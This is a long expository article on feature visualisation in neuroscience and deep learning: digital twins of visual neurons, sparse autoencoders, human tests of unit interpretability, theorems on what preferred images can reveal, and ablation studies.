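A digital twin requires more preparation than closed-loop evolution, but once it exists, experiments on it take almost no effort. Researchers record neurons' responses to hundreds or thousands of pictures, train the twin to predict them, and test it on pictures it wasn't trained on. The twin then provides a gradient for every neuron in the recording, while closed-loop evolution usually works on one site at a time. Researchers can also follow the gradient downhill to find the images that excite a neuron least, as in *Dual-feature selectivity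 enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*.

The standard measure of a twin's accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest correlation that the neuron's variability allows. A perfect twin would score 1. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg, 2019) drew on existing recordings of 355 V1 neurons in macaques viewing 270 natural images. Its network scored 0.556 on average, or 0.69 for neurons that averaged more than five spikes a second.

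Even an accurate twin can lead the search to the wrong image. Suppose one image would make the neuron fire 10 spikes and the twin predicts 9, while another would make it fire 6 and the twin predicts 11. Gradient ascent on the twin will choose the second image, because it favours images whose responses the twin overestimates. Showing the images to the animal is therefore essential. A twin may also predict responses well without computing them as the brain does. Some later models of V4 are compact enough to inspect, and reverse predictivity tests whether neurons can predict a model's units.

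In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tested the method in V4 of three macaques. They predicted each site's activity from the internal activations of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and synthesised images to drive individual sites as strongly as possible. At a typical site, these images raised the firing rate about 40% above the highest rate that natural images had produced. However, the natural images were only 640 grey pictures of 64 objects placed on unrelated backgrounds, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), which reuses the data.

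Bashivan and colleagues also tried to activate one site while keeping the others quiet. This second goal is a stricter test of the twin, because a high-contrast image might raise the activity of many neurons without matching any of them in particular. The team described their control over whole groups of sites as unprecedented but not yet perfect.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues studied V1 in mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded from thousands of neurons at once by using a microscope to measure a fluorescent signal that rises when neurons fire. Each image stayed on the screen for half a second. Their twin had three convolutional layers that all the neurons shared, followed by a separate set of weights for each neuron. They called the cycle of recording, modelling and testing an inception loop.

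*Inception in visual cortex*, a preprint, reports that when the synthesised images were shown to the same mice, the target neurons responded significantly more to them than to the best images from linear models. This was a demanding comparison because linear models were the standard description of V1. Many of the preferred images were not the simple edges or stripes that textbooks predict. Some neurons responded most to checkerboards or sharp corners, according to one of the researchers quoted in Medical Xpress (2019).

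Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images activated neurons more than images optimised on a convolutional model did. An evolutionary search scores images by the neuron's recorded responses, so errors in a model of the neuron don't affect it. However, digital twins have improved since 2019, and only a twin makes it practical to compare millions of images for each neuron.

### High-low frequency detectors

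Researchers found high-low frequency detectors in an artificial network before they found evidence of something similar in a brain. Ludwig Schubert and colleagues described the detectors in InceptionV1 in 2021. These units in the network's early layers respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and only gradual changes in brightness on the other. They differ in which side needs the detail and in the angle of the border between the sides. Such a border often marks the edge of an object in a photograph, because the object is in focus and the background is blurred.

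The weights help explain how these units work. Earlier channels that respond to fine detail excite the unit on one side of its receptive field and inhibit it on the other. Earlier channels that respond to coarse patterns do the reverse.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence from mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. On the first day, they showed mice 5,100 photographs. Overnight, they trained digital twins of the neurons and synthesised images, then tested them on the same neurons the next day. The twins had a median accuracy of 0.71 across 33,714 neurons.

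Besides each neuron's preferred image, Ding and colleagues synthesised 20 others. They made these as different from one another as possible while keeping the twin's predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum. In the mice, the new images produced 75% of the response to the preferred image on average. Only 0.006% of 41 million crops from photographs reached the 85% level in the twin, so the top image from a smaller dataset could easily have missed what these neurons respond to.

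For many neurons, one part of the receptive field had to contain the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other part could contain any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues called these bipartite cells. To test this description, they made new images by combining the fixed pattern with random pieces of the texture. These drove the neurons 86% as well as the original 20 images. Images made entirely of texture were only 31% as effective, so the fixed pattern matters.

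In 77% of the neurons, the textured part preferred finer detail than the fixed part did, a pattern that resembles the high-low frequency detectors. Ding and colleagues then filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes of different widths and angles and ran these images through the twins. For 99.1% of the neurons, the most effective crop contained a border between two striped regions. The stripes on either side differed only in width for 39.2% of all the neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. By contrast, most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single set of stripes.

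The mouse neurons therefore seem to share the network units' preference for a border between fine and coarse patterns. The similarity is inexact, because many neurons responded best to a border that also involved a change of angle, and the network units are not defined by a fixed pattern on one side and a movable texture on the other. Ding and colleagues tested the striped birds only on the twins, so nobody has shown that changing the width of the stripes alone has this effect in living mice. They note that primates may differ.

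### Human brain regions

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they usually use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so a preferred image for a voxel or a whole region shows what its neurons respond to on average.

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, fitted a separate network to each of four brain regions known for responding to faces, bodies, words or places. The networks started with random weights and learned only from photographs and the fMRI responses of four people, without any labels. For new photographs, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was about 65% of the highest that measurement noise allowed. They then used Network Dissection to label the networks' units.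 The best label was "heads" for the face area, "signboards" for the word area and "person" for the body area.

They also retrained the networks without any images of the region's preferred category, and the selectivity mostly remained. For example, a network could become selective for faces by learning how the face area responds to pictures without faces. The face area's activity therefore seems to depend on general visual patterns that are common in faces but also occur elsewhere. This fits the shared motifs in monkey IT and is another reason to be careful with names such as "face detector".

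In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised images for seven human brain regions using TRIBE v2, an existing model from Meta. The model predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of a network trained on video. For each region, they used gradient ascent to maximise its predicted activity minus the average predicted activity of the rest of the cortex. Without this subtraction, the images tended to activate many regions at once. Bladon and Bent ran 3,000 steps from each of five random starts per region.

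The images for V1 showed small edges and swirls, and those for V4 showed curves two to three times as large. All five images for MT, a region that responds to motion, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the images were still. The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for the place area contained mostly straight parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent did not claim that these looked like places.

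They avoided generators, which might have added faces of their own, but they still imposed a prior by limiting fine detail and using only shades of grey. Allowing colour raised the face area's predicted activation only from 0.339 to 0.343, but it covered the face with a fine pink and green texture.

A photograph of a face had a predicted activation of 0.080, about a quarter of the synthesised image's. Bladon and Bent compared just one photograph and one drawing, and they did not scan anyone. Their images show what TRIBE v2 predicts, and gradient ascent may have exploited errors in the model, as it can with any digital twin. Showing the images to people in a scanner would test whether the predictions hold.

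The most recognisable face that Bladon and Bent produced had a lower predicted activation than another image for the same region, and they put it in their main figure in place of one of the original five results. They recommend looking at several runs to choose a representative image, instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This makes the images easier to interpret, but it also lets expectations influence the choice, because someone who already knows that a region responds to faces will tend to pick the image that looks most like a face.

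## How far preferred images predict a unit's other responses

A researcher who calls a unit a "face detector" because of its preferred images is predicting that it will also respond to faces that ranked nowhere near the top, and much less to everything else. The preferred images can't confirm this, because they all come from one extreme of the unit's range of responses. The top nine of a million photographs show only that the other 999,991 produce weaker responses. Theorems also show that, for networks in general, feature visualisation cannot determine whether such a prediction is correct.

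### One unit, several features

Unit 4e:55 is the polysemantic channel in InceptionV1 whose synthesised images showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars as the explanation, because the synthesised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A researcher who saw only cat faces would give the unit a name that doesn't cover its responses to cars.

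Polysemantic units also make a network's connections harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships between features.

Olah and colleagues think such units result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several units that also represent other features. They found an example in the middle of InceptionV1, where one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car unit, and the car feature is instead spread over several units that mostly seem to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it is unlikely to have mixed them because it couldn't tell them apart. A more likely reason is that mixing lets a layer represent more features than it has units.

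Suppose a layer has three units, A, B and C, which respond to poodles, terriers and beagles. A car activates all three at 0.58. The next layer computes a poodle score, A − 0.6, and a car score, 0.58 × (A + B + C) − 0.6, and sets negative scores to zero:

| Photograph | A, B, C | Poodle score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Car | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Poodle and terrier | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

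Three units now carry four features, and the scores are correct for any photograph that contains only one of them. The last row shows that two breeds together produce a high car score with no car in the picture. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Larger layers can carry many more features this way, because a layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

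Unit A's top images would all show poodles, but it also responds to cars at 58% of its maximum, which no one would expect from the label "poodle detector."

### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

If a network spreads its features over many units, researchers need to look for patterns of activation across units. A sparse autoencoder does this in much the same way as Olshausen and Field's program found patterns in patches of photographs. It approximates a layer's list of activations, h, as a sum:

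h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a learned pattern across the layer's units, and each a is the amount of that pattern in the current input. There are usually many more patterns than units, but training keeps all but a few of the amounts at zero for any given input. In the example with dogs and cars, a successful autoencoder would learn the patterns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and would represent a car using only the last one. Researchers can then treat each amount as a unit and look for its preferred images. They have found additional curve detectors in InceptionV1 this way.

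In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as the layer had activations (7,680 features for five of the models). At most 38 features could be active for any image patch. The reconstructions captured 71% to 90% of the variance in the original activations, so each autoencoder lost some of what the layer represented.

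The same activations can also have more than one sparse description. If poodles and terriers often appeared together, the autoencoder could describe (1, 1, 0) with its poodle and terrier patterns, or learn a fifth pattern, (0.71, 0.71, 0), for the pair. The fifth pattern describes the pair with one active feature instead of two, so training may favour it even if the rest of the network never uses "poodle with terrier" as a feature. The patterns an autoencoder learns depend on how many it can have, how many can be active at once, and its random starting values.

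Colin and colleagues measured the effect of the random start by training a second autoencoder for each model. They counted a feature as stable if the second autoencoder had learned a pattern whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.5. The share of stable features ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. This criterion is lenient because a cosine of 0.5 allows an angle of almost 60 degrees between the two patterns. The features from one autoencoder are therefore one of several useful descriptions of a layer.

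### What a neuron responds to least

Calling a unit a "detector" also suggests that it responds equally weakly, or not at all, to everything it doesn't detect. This need not be true of a biological neuron that fires even when the screen is blank, because some images can push its firing rate below its blank-screen rate.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a 2025 preprint published in *eLife* in November 2026, examined both ends of the range. The researchers used recordings from 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons, with two macaques for each area. The monkeys saw 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session. The researchers trained digital twins and kept those whose predictions for new images correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses. This left 443 neurons in V1 but only 205 in V4.

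They then ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins. Some neurons were sparse, meaning they responded strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. Others gave graded responses on both sides of their baseline. There was no gap between the two kinds, so the researchers chose a cut-off, which put 315 V1 neurons and 168 V4 neurons in the non-sparse group.

For the non-sparse neurons, the researchers found the most and least activating images by ranking photographs and by following the twin's gradient up or down. They gave all the images the same total contrast energy within the receptive field, so that faintness alone could not explain a low response. A neuron's least activating images resembled one another about as much as its most activating images did. In V4, for example, one set might share a type of curved contour and the other a texture or combination of colours.

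Standard models of V1 don't predict the least activating images of real V1 neurons. In simulated simple cells, these images had the same stripes as the preferred ones, shifted so that light and dark changed places. In simulated complex cells, they had nothing in common with each other. In the real neurons, the least activating images also differed from the preferred ones in tilt, fineness and texture.

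To test how well a neuron's most and least activating images predict its responses to other images, the researchers measured how similar each of 200,000 images was to both extremes, using a network adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. For non-sparse V4 neurons, the two similarities together explained an average of 23% of the variance in the twin's predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing only the least activating images with random ones also reduced the variance explained. For sparse neurons, the two similarities explained 13%, and the least activating images contributed almost nothing. Most of the variance remains unexplained for both groups, perhaps partly because the similarity measure is crude.

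The researchers checked the twins against recorded responses to test images, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. For each neuron, they looked up the recorded response to the image with the lowest predicted response. In non-sparse neurons, this recorded response was typically below baseline. In sparse neurons, it could fall anywhere in the range, as it would for an image picked at random. The researchers also trained a second set of twins, using a different design for V4, and got similar predictions about which images were extreme.

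The check on recorded responses is the stronger evidence, since two models trained on similar data can share errors. But it covers only a small set of photographs, not the synthesised images or the extremes of the 1.2 million. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on the twins. Other teams have shown the most exciting images to animals and confirmed that they elicit strong responses, but hardly any have tested the least exciting images this way.

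### Testing supposed object detectors

A unit with only one preferred feature and no interesting suppression can still be a poor detector. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues applied several measures of selectivity to the same 5,210 units in AlexNet, drawn from the last three layers before the output. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

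One unit seemed to detect Monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the unit's top 60 photographs that show Monarchs | 98% |
| Class selectivity | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarch photographs that are in the top 60 | 5% |
| Share of photographs above the best threshold that show something else | more than 99% |

By the first measure, the unit easily qualifies as a detector, since Zhou and colleagues had required only that a name fit more than three-quarters of the top 60 crops. Class selectivity compares the unit's average activation for Monarchs, μ₁, with its average for all other photographs, μ₂:

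class selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

The unit's average activation was about 39 for Monarchs, so a score of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for all other photographs. That second average is so low because nearly 600,000 photographs did not activate the unit at all. It doesn't show that more than 100,000 photographs without Monarchs did activate the unit.

The last two rows in the table concern the photographs that a top-60 list leaves out. Only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs were in the top 60. The others were scattered over the whole range of activations, and 72 had an activation of zero. A lower activation threshold includes more Monarchs but also more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of Monarchs above it plus the share of other photographs below it, and almost all the photographs above this threshold showed something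 other than a Monarch.

That final figure sounds worse than it is because Monarchs are so rare in the collection. If a threshold let through 90% of the Monarchs and 10% of the other photographs, about 1,100 Monarchs and 72,000 other photographs would pass, so 98% of the photographs that passed would be false alarms. In a test with equal numbers of each, the same unit would be right 90% of the time at that threshold. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found to be fairly accurate might look just as bad by Gale and colleagues' measure. How well a label predicts therefore depends on the direction of the inference. A Monarch in the photograph may be a good reason to expect some activation, even though activation is very weak evidence of a Monarch.

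A stricter measure, which needs no threshold, is the share of a class's members that activate the unit more than every photograph outside the class. The highest share for any unit in the three layers was 8%, for Monarchs. Gale and colleagues also plotted the responses of three units from newer networks that had the highest Network Dissection scores for buses. On average, buses activated these units more than other objects did, but the responses overlapped heavily, and none of the units would have passed the three-quarters test.

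Gale and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers of these networks contain no object detectors. The tests used ImageNet's classes, so it seems safer to conclude only that the layers contain no detectors for those classes. The Monarch unit may respond quite reliably to something that isn't an ImageNet class, such as a pattern of orange and black. Gale and colleagues themselves think it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in photographs of Monarchs.

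Synthesised images did not make units easier to name. Gale and colleagues used a generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units and asked five or six people per unit whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For 59% of the output units, at least 80% of viewers said yes, but this was true of only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the layer after it. Even for those few hidden units, the name people gave usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

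### Choosing between two photographs

These measures compare a unit with a fixed list of classes. Another approach is to show people the preferred images and ask them to predict the unit's response to new photographs. This also works for features that have no name.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test for channels of InceptionV1. In the main version, a participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel most and nine that activate it least, alongside two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's range. The participant picks the new photograph that they think activates the channel strongly, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing.

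The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised with the frequency-space method. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised when they turned out to be more helpful:

| Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine most and nine least activating, 10 participants | 92% | 82% |
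| Nine most and nine least activating, 23 other participants | 91% | 72% |
| One most activating image, the same 23 participants | 73% | 64% |

With photographs, the first group also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels chosen for their easily interpreted synthesised images than for channels chosen at random, but the difference was not statistically significant.

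Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable for judging usefulness, but it leaves open whether synthesised images better show how a unit would respond to unusual images. The single-image results matter more for everyday practice, because many publications show just one synthesised image per unit. When people saw only one such image, they were wrong about a third of the time, even though they were choosing between images at opposite extremes of the unit's activation.

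Other researchers adopted the task as a standard of interpretability. For example, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses this kind of human judgement to check an automatic index.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of synthesised images often argue that these images isolate the cause of a unit's response. A photograph of a dog's face can't show whether a unit responds to the whole face or just an eye, but a synthesised image that contains only eyes suggests that the unit responds to eyes. If this is right, people who have seen the synthesised images should be able to predict how covering the eye in a photograph changes the unit's response.

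Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested this with InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and moved a 90-pixel square patch over it. They kept two versions, one with the patch where it reduced the activation most and one where it reduced it least. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the version that activated the channel more. Fifty participants saw each kind of reference image, and another 50 saw none.

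Participants answered correctly in about 67% of trials with synthesised reference images. They scored 66 to 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. With no reference images, they scored 60%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the public, so a lack of effort or understanding is unlikely to explain the low scores.

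People probably reached the 60% by using what they know about photographs in general. Always choosing the version in which the main object stays visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the one in which the patch covers the less varied area. With a channel's preferred images, people scored about 7 percentage points higher than with the photograph alone, and only about 4 points higher than either simple rule.

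The test used patches of a fixed size and shape, which can't neatly cover an eye or an ear. For some photographs, the two versions also differed little in activation, and accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was smaller. These problems affected every kind of reference image equally, so they don't explain why the synthesised images had no advantage over photographs.

### Larger models and less extreme photographs

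Units in networks newer than InceptionV1 might be easier to understand, for example because a network with more units has less need for superposition. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-photograph task on nine models. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

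With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model. No newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Synthesised images were again less helpful than photographs in every model for which the researchers made them.

They then made the task harder for two of the models. They kept the same reference images but took the two new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, such as the 99th percentile instead of the very top. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection does, but accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and came close to chance with synthesised images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers tested only photographs as references.

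This is the most direct evidence that a unit's preferred images are a poor guide to its other responses. In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 lie above the 99th percentile, and the nine references come from the very top of those. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the less extreme photographs might form a separate group that activates the unit for a different reason, as they could if the unit were polysemantic. They found that the number of photographs fell smoothly towards high activations, without a separate peak at the top. A smooth curve doesn't rule out several features, though, because their distributions can overlap. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were also not reliably the easier ones to predict in the harder versions.

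### Solving the task by elimination

Colin and colleagues argue that even the scores at the extremes are too high, because participants can group the images by meaning without understanding the unit. For example, if the least activating references include corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can rule out that photograph and choose the other.

They tested this on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. They replaced the most activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what activates it. The least activating references and the two new photographs stayed the same. If the task measured only an understanding of the unit's preferred feature, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials and 53.6% for ViT-B/32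 over 1,840 trials, both significantly above chance.

The difference between the two baselines affects how the models compare. The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. But another common correction, dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, gives 23 ÷ 40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 26.4 ÷ 46.4 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The three-point difference in raw accuracy therefore can't show which model is easier to interpret.

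Elimination affects some of the older results more than others. Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images even when Borowski and colleagues showed no least activating references, so elimination can't fully explain their advantage. It also can't explain the results of the experiment with covered patches, because both choices came from the same photograph and a control group measured how well people did without references. The sharp drop in scores for less extreme photographs is harder to interpret. Some of it may have occurred because the wrong answer no longer resembled the least activating references, which would make elimination harder. If so, people tested with extreme photographs understood the unit less well than their scores suggested, and understanding fell less than scores did when the photographs became less extreme.

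In another test by Colin and colleagues, participants saw a MACO image of a sparse autoencoder's feature, nine top-activating photographs, and maps of where the feature was active in them. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph, so there was no wrong photograph to eliminate. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the peak scored 100. In a separate task, participants described the feature in their own words.

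The median score for clicks was 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Four models of similar size trained without class labels, including CLIP and DINOv3, scored between 71 and 80. Scores for descriptions followed a similar pattern. Scores did not rise with a model's accuracy on ImageNet, which agrees with the 2023 finding that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. However, with only six models, the comparison could have detected only a very strong relationship. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions did score higher.

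In the new test, participants locate where a feature is active in a photograph that contains it. They don't predict whether the feature will be active or how strongly, so the test can't replace the harder versions of the earlier task. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features but located those features least accurately.

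## Why a preferred image fixes neither a unit's computation nor its use

Suppose two units, P and Q, each receive two pixels, a and b, whose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. P computes max(0, a − b), and Q computes a(1 − b). Both units have the same preferred image, in which a is white and b is black, and both respond to it with an activation of 1.

| a | b | P = max(0, a − b) | Q = a(1 − b) |
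|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

P measures how much brighter a is than b, so it gives 0 for any uniform grey. Q responds to the extent that a is bright and b is dark, so it gives 0.25 for mid-grey. The two units agree whenever a is 1 or b is 0. A researcher who started from the preferred image and varied one pixel at a time would therefore get the same tuning curves for both units, and would have to change both pixels together to tell the units apart.

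Even a complete list of a unit's responses doesn't show how the unit computes them. Unit R computes max(a, b) − b, which is a − b if a is the brighter pixel and 0 otherwise. R therefore gives the same response as P to every possible image. But P subtracts first and then sets negative results to zero, while R first finds the brighter value and then subtracts b. A researcher could distinguish them by cutting the connection that subtracts b. P would then compute a, and R would compute max(a, b). If pixel a is black and pixel b is white, P would now give 0 and R would give 1.

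### What the two extremes can guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that the problem with P and Q is very general. In their theorems, pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a user who knows a unit's most and least activating images and the activations for both tries to predict its response to a new image. If the user always guesses halfway between the two activations, the guess is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. No method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error for units in general, because for any method, some unit with the same two images and activations has a response to some image that differs from the prediction by at least half the range.

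Knowing more about the unit might help, so Geirhos and colleagues also proved results under various assumptions:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user always predict its response to within a small error? | Can the user always tell whether its response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, even one trained to minimise its errors on data | No | No |
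| Its response can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is piecewise linear, as in networks built from rectifiers | No | No |
| Its response is monotonic, or is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, with more than one pixel | No | No |
| It is linear with one pixel, or constant | Yes | Yes |

When each pixel's value is limited separately, the best image for a linear unit with several pixels reveals only the signs of its weights. Suppose one unit computes 0.1 + 0.9a − 0.1b and another computes 0.9 + 0.1a − 0.9b, where a and b range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both reach their maximum of 1 when a is white and b is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. But two white pixels give 0.9 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second. If the limit were on the image's total energy instead, the two extreme images and their activations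 would determine a linear unit completely.

These theorems concern what a user can guarantee, not how often trained networks contain units this misleading. People who saw the preferred images of InceptionV1's channels did much better than chance at choosing between two photographs, so real units must be more predictable than the worst case. But the theorems show that any such success depends on something besides the two extremes, such as regularities in photographs or in what networks tend to learn.

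Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. To test this in InceptionV1, they started from a photograph that strongly activated each unit, ran gradient ascent, and measured how much the gradient's direction changed. Units whose gradient turned less over the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and not statistically significant. They describe this as very preliminary evidence.

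### Photographs and synthesised images inside the same network

The theorems do not establish how an ordinary network processes synthesised images. Geirhos and colleagues studied this with the output units of InceptionV1, because each represents a known class. If the network processes a synthesised image of a crocodile the same way as a photograph of one, the two images should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers.

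They measured this similarity in each layer by correlating the rank order of the activations. They then rescaled the scores so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class, such as two crocodiles, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, synthesised images scored about 0 when compared with photographs of their own class. In many of these layers, the activations for crocodile photographs were as similar to those for pizza photographs as to those for the synthesised crocodile. The similarity between synthesised images and photographs of their class increased in the last third.

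The synthesised images therefore seem to produce the right output largely through different processing from photographs, which makes them a doubtful guide to how the network recognises crocodiles in photographs. But the correlation counts every unit in a layer, including those that don't affect the crocodile score. Synthesised images have unusual colours and textures, and some of the difference may come from units that respond to these without affecting the output. Comparing only the units that contribute to the score would be a better test. Further tests would also be needed to extend the result to units in early layers, because an image passes through much less of the network before reaching them.

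The version published in 2024, *Don't trust your eyes*, proposes this comparison as a sanity check for feature visualisation. VITAL should do better on this check because it matches a synthesised image's activations in several layers to those of photographs.

### Units that no photograph activates

Some units in ordinary networks have an activation of zero for every photograph in the ImageNet training set. Geirhos and colleagues call them silent units and found them in all four networks they examined:

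| Network | Silent channels | Silent neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 (0.20%) | 100,585 (4.36%) |
| ResNet-50 | 156 (0.69%) | 218,994 (2.28%) |
| ResNet-152 | 433 (0.60%) | 669,973 (3.18%) |
| InceptionV1 | 0 | 11 |

Silent channels are more interesting than silent single neurons. A single neuron may be silent just because its feature never appears in its part of the image, but a silent channel is inactive at every position.

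Geirhos and colleagues synthesised preferred images for five silent and five active channels, picked at random from one layer of ResNet-50. All ten images showed the usual kinds of pattern, with no obvious difference between the two groups. A silent channel passes only zeros to the next layer for every photograph in the collection, so it can't help to classify any of them. Its synthesised image shows what would activate the channel, but none of the photographs does.

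Fewer than 1% of the channels were silent, so most synthesised images come from channels that photographs do activate. Silent channels are also easy to detect, because every photograph in a ranking would score zero. Papers that show a unit's synthesised image should also report how strongly photographs activate the unit.

### Where a unit sends its output

An active unit's preferred image still doesn't show what later units do with its output. In the classic demonstration, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988, *Network model of shape-from-shading*) trained a small network to work out how a surface curves from the shading in an image. Some units inside the network developed receptive fields like those of the cortical cells that researchers usually call edge or bar detectors.

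The network's task was not to find edges or bars, though. Lehky and Sejnowski examined these units' projective fields (their outgoing connections) and found that some units signalled whether the surface was convex or concave, which the receptive fields alone had not revealed.

A simplified example shows how an "edge detector" can do such a job. Suppose light comes from above, so that a bump is lighter at the top and a hollow is lighter at the bottom. A unit subtracts the brightness of the bottom half of its field from that of the top half, both measured from mid-grey. A sharp edge with values of 1 and −1 gives an activation of 2, and the gentle shading of a bump, with values of 0.3 and −0.3, gives 0.6. The unit's preferred image is therefore the sharp edge. The unit can help to detect convex surfaces by exciting a later unit that signals bumps, help to trace outlines by exciting one that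 combines the outputs of a row of such units, or do both. In a later passage that Geirhos and colleagues quote, Sejnowski wrote that "the same neuron can have more than one function depending on where it projects".

The same reasoning applies to Network Dissection, which also leaves out where a unit's output goes, and to the cells that Hubel and Wiesel described. Lehky and Sejnowski showed with their network that the receptive fields of cells in V1 would be suitable for recovering shape from shading, but not that the cells actually help to do this.

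### Removing a unit from a network

Following a unit's output through many layers is laborious, so researchers often rely on ablation to test how the network uses it. They hold the unit's activation at zero and measure how the network's performance changes.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) examines whether units that prefer one class are more important than other units. The researchers tested a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time, or one whole channel in the convolutional networks, and measured how the error on test images changed. For each unit, they also computed the class selectivity score that Gale and colleagues later applied to the Monarch unit.

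Class selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its rank correlation with the damage from ablation was only 0.095 in the digit network, and it was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. That negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective channels was no more damaging than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods that find a unit's best input, including activation maximisation, may therefore be misleading.

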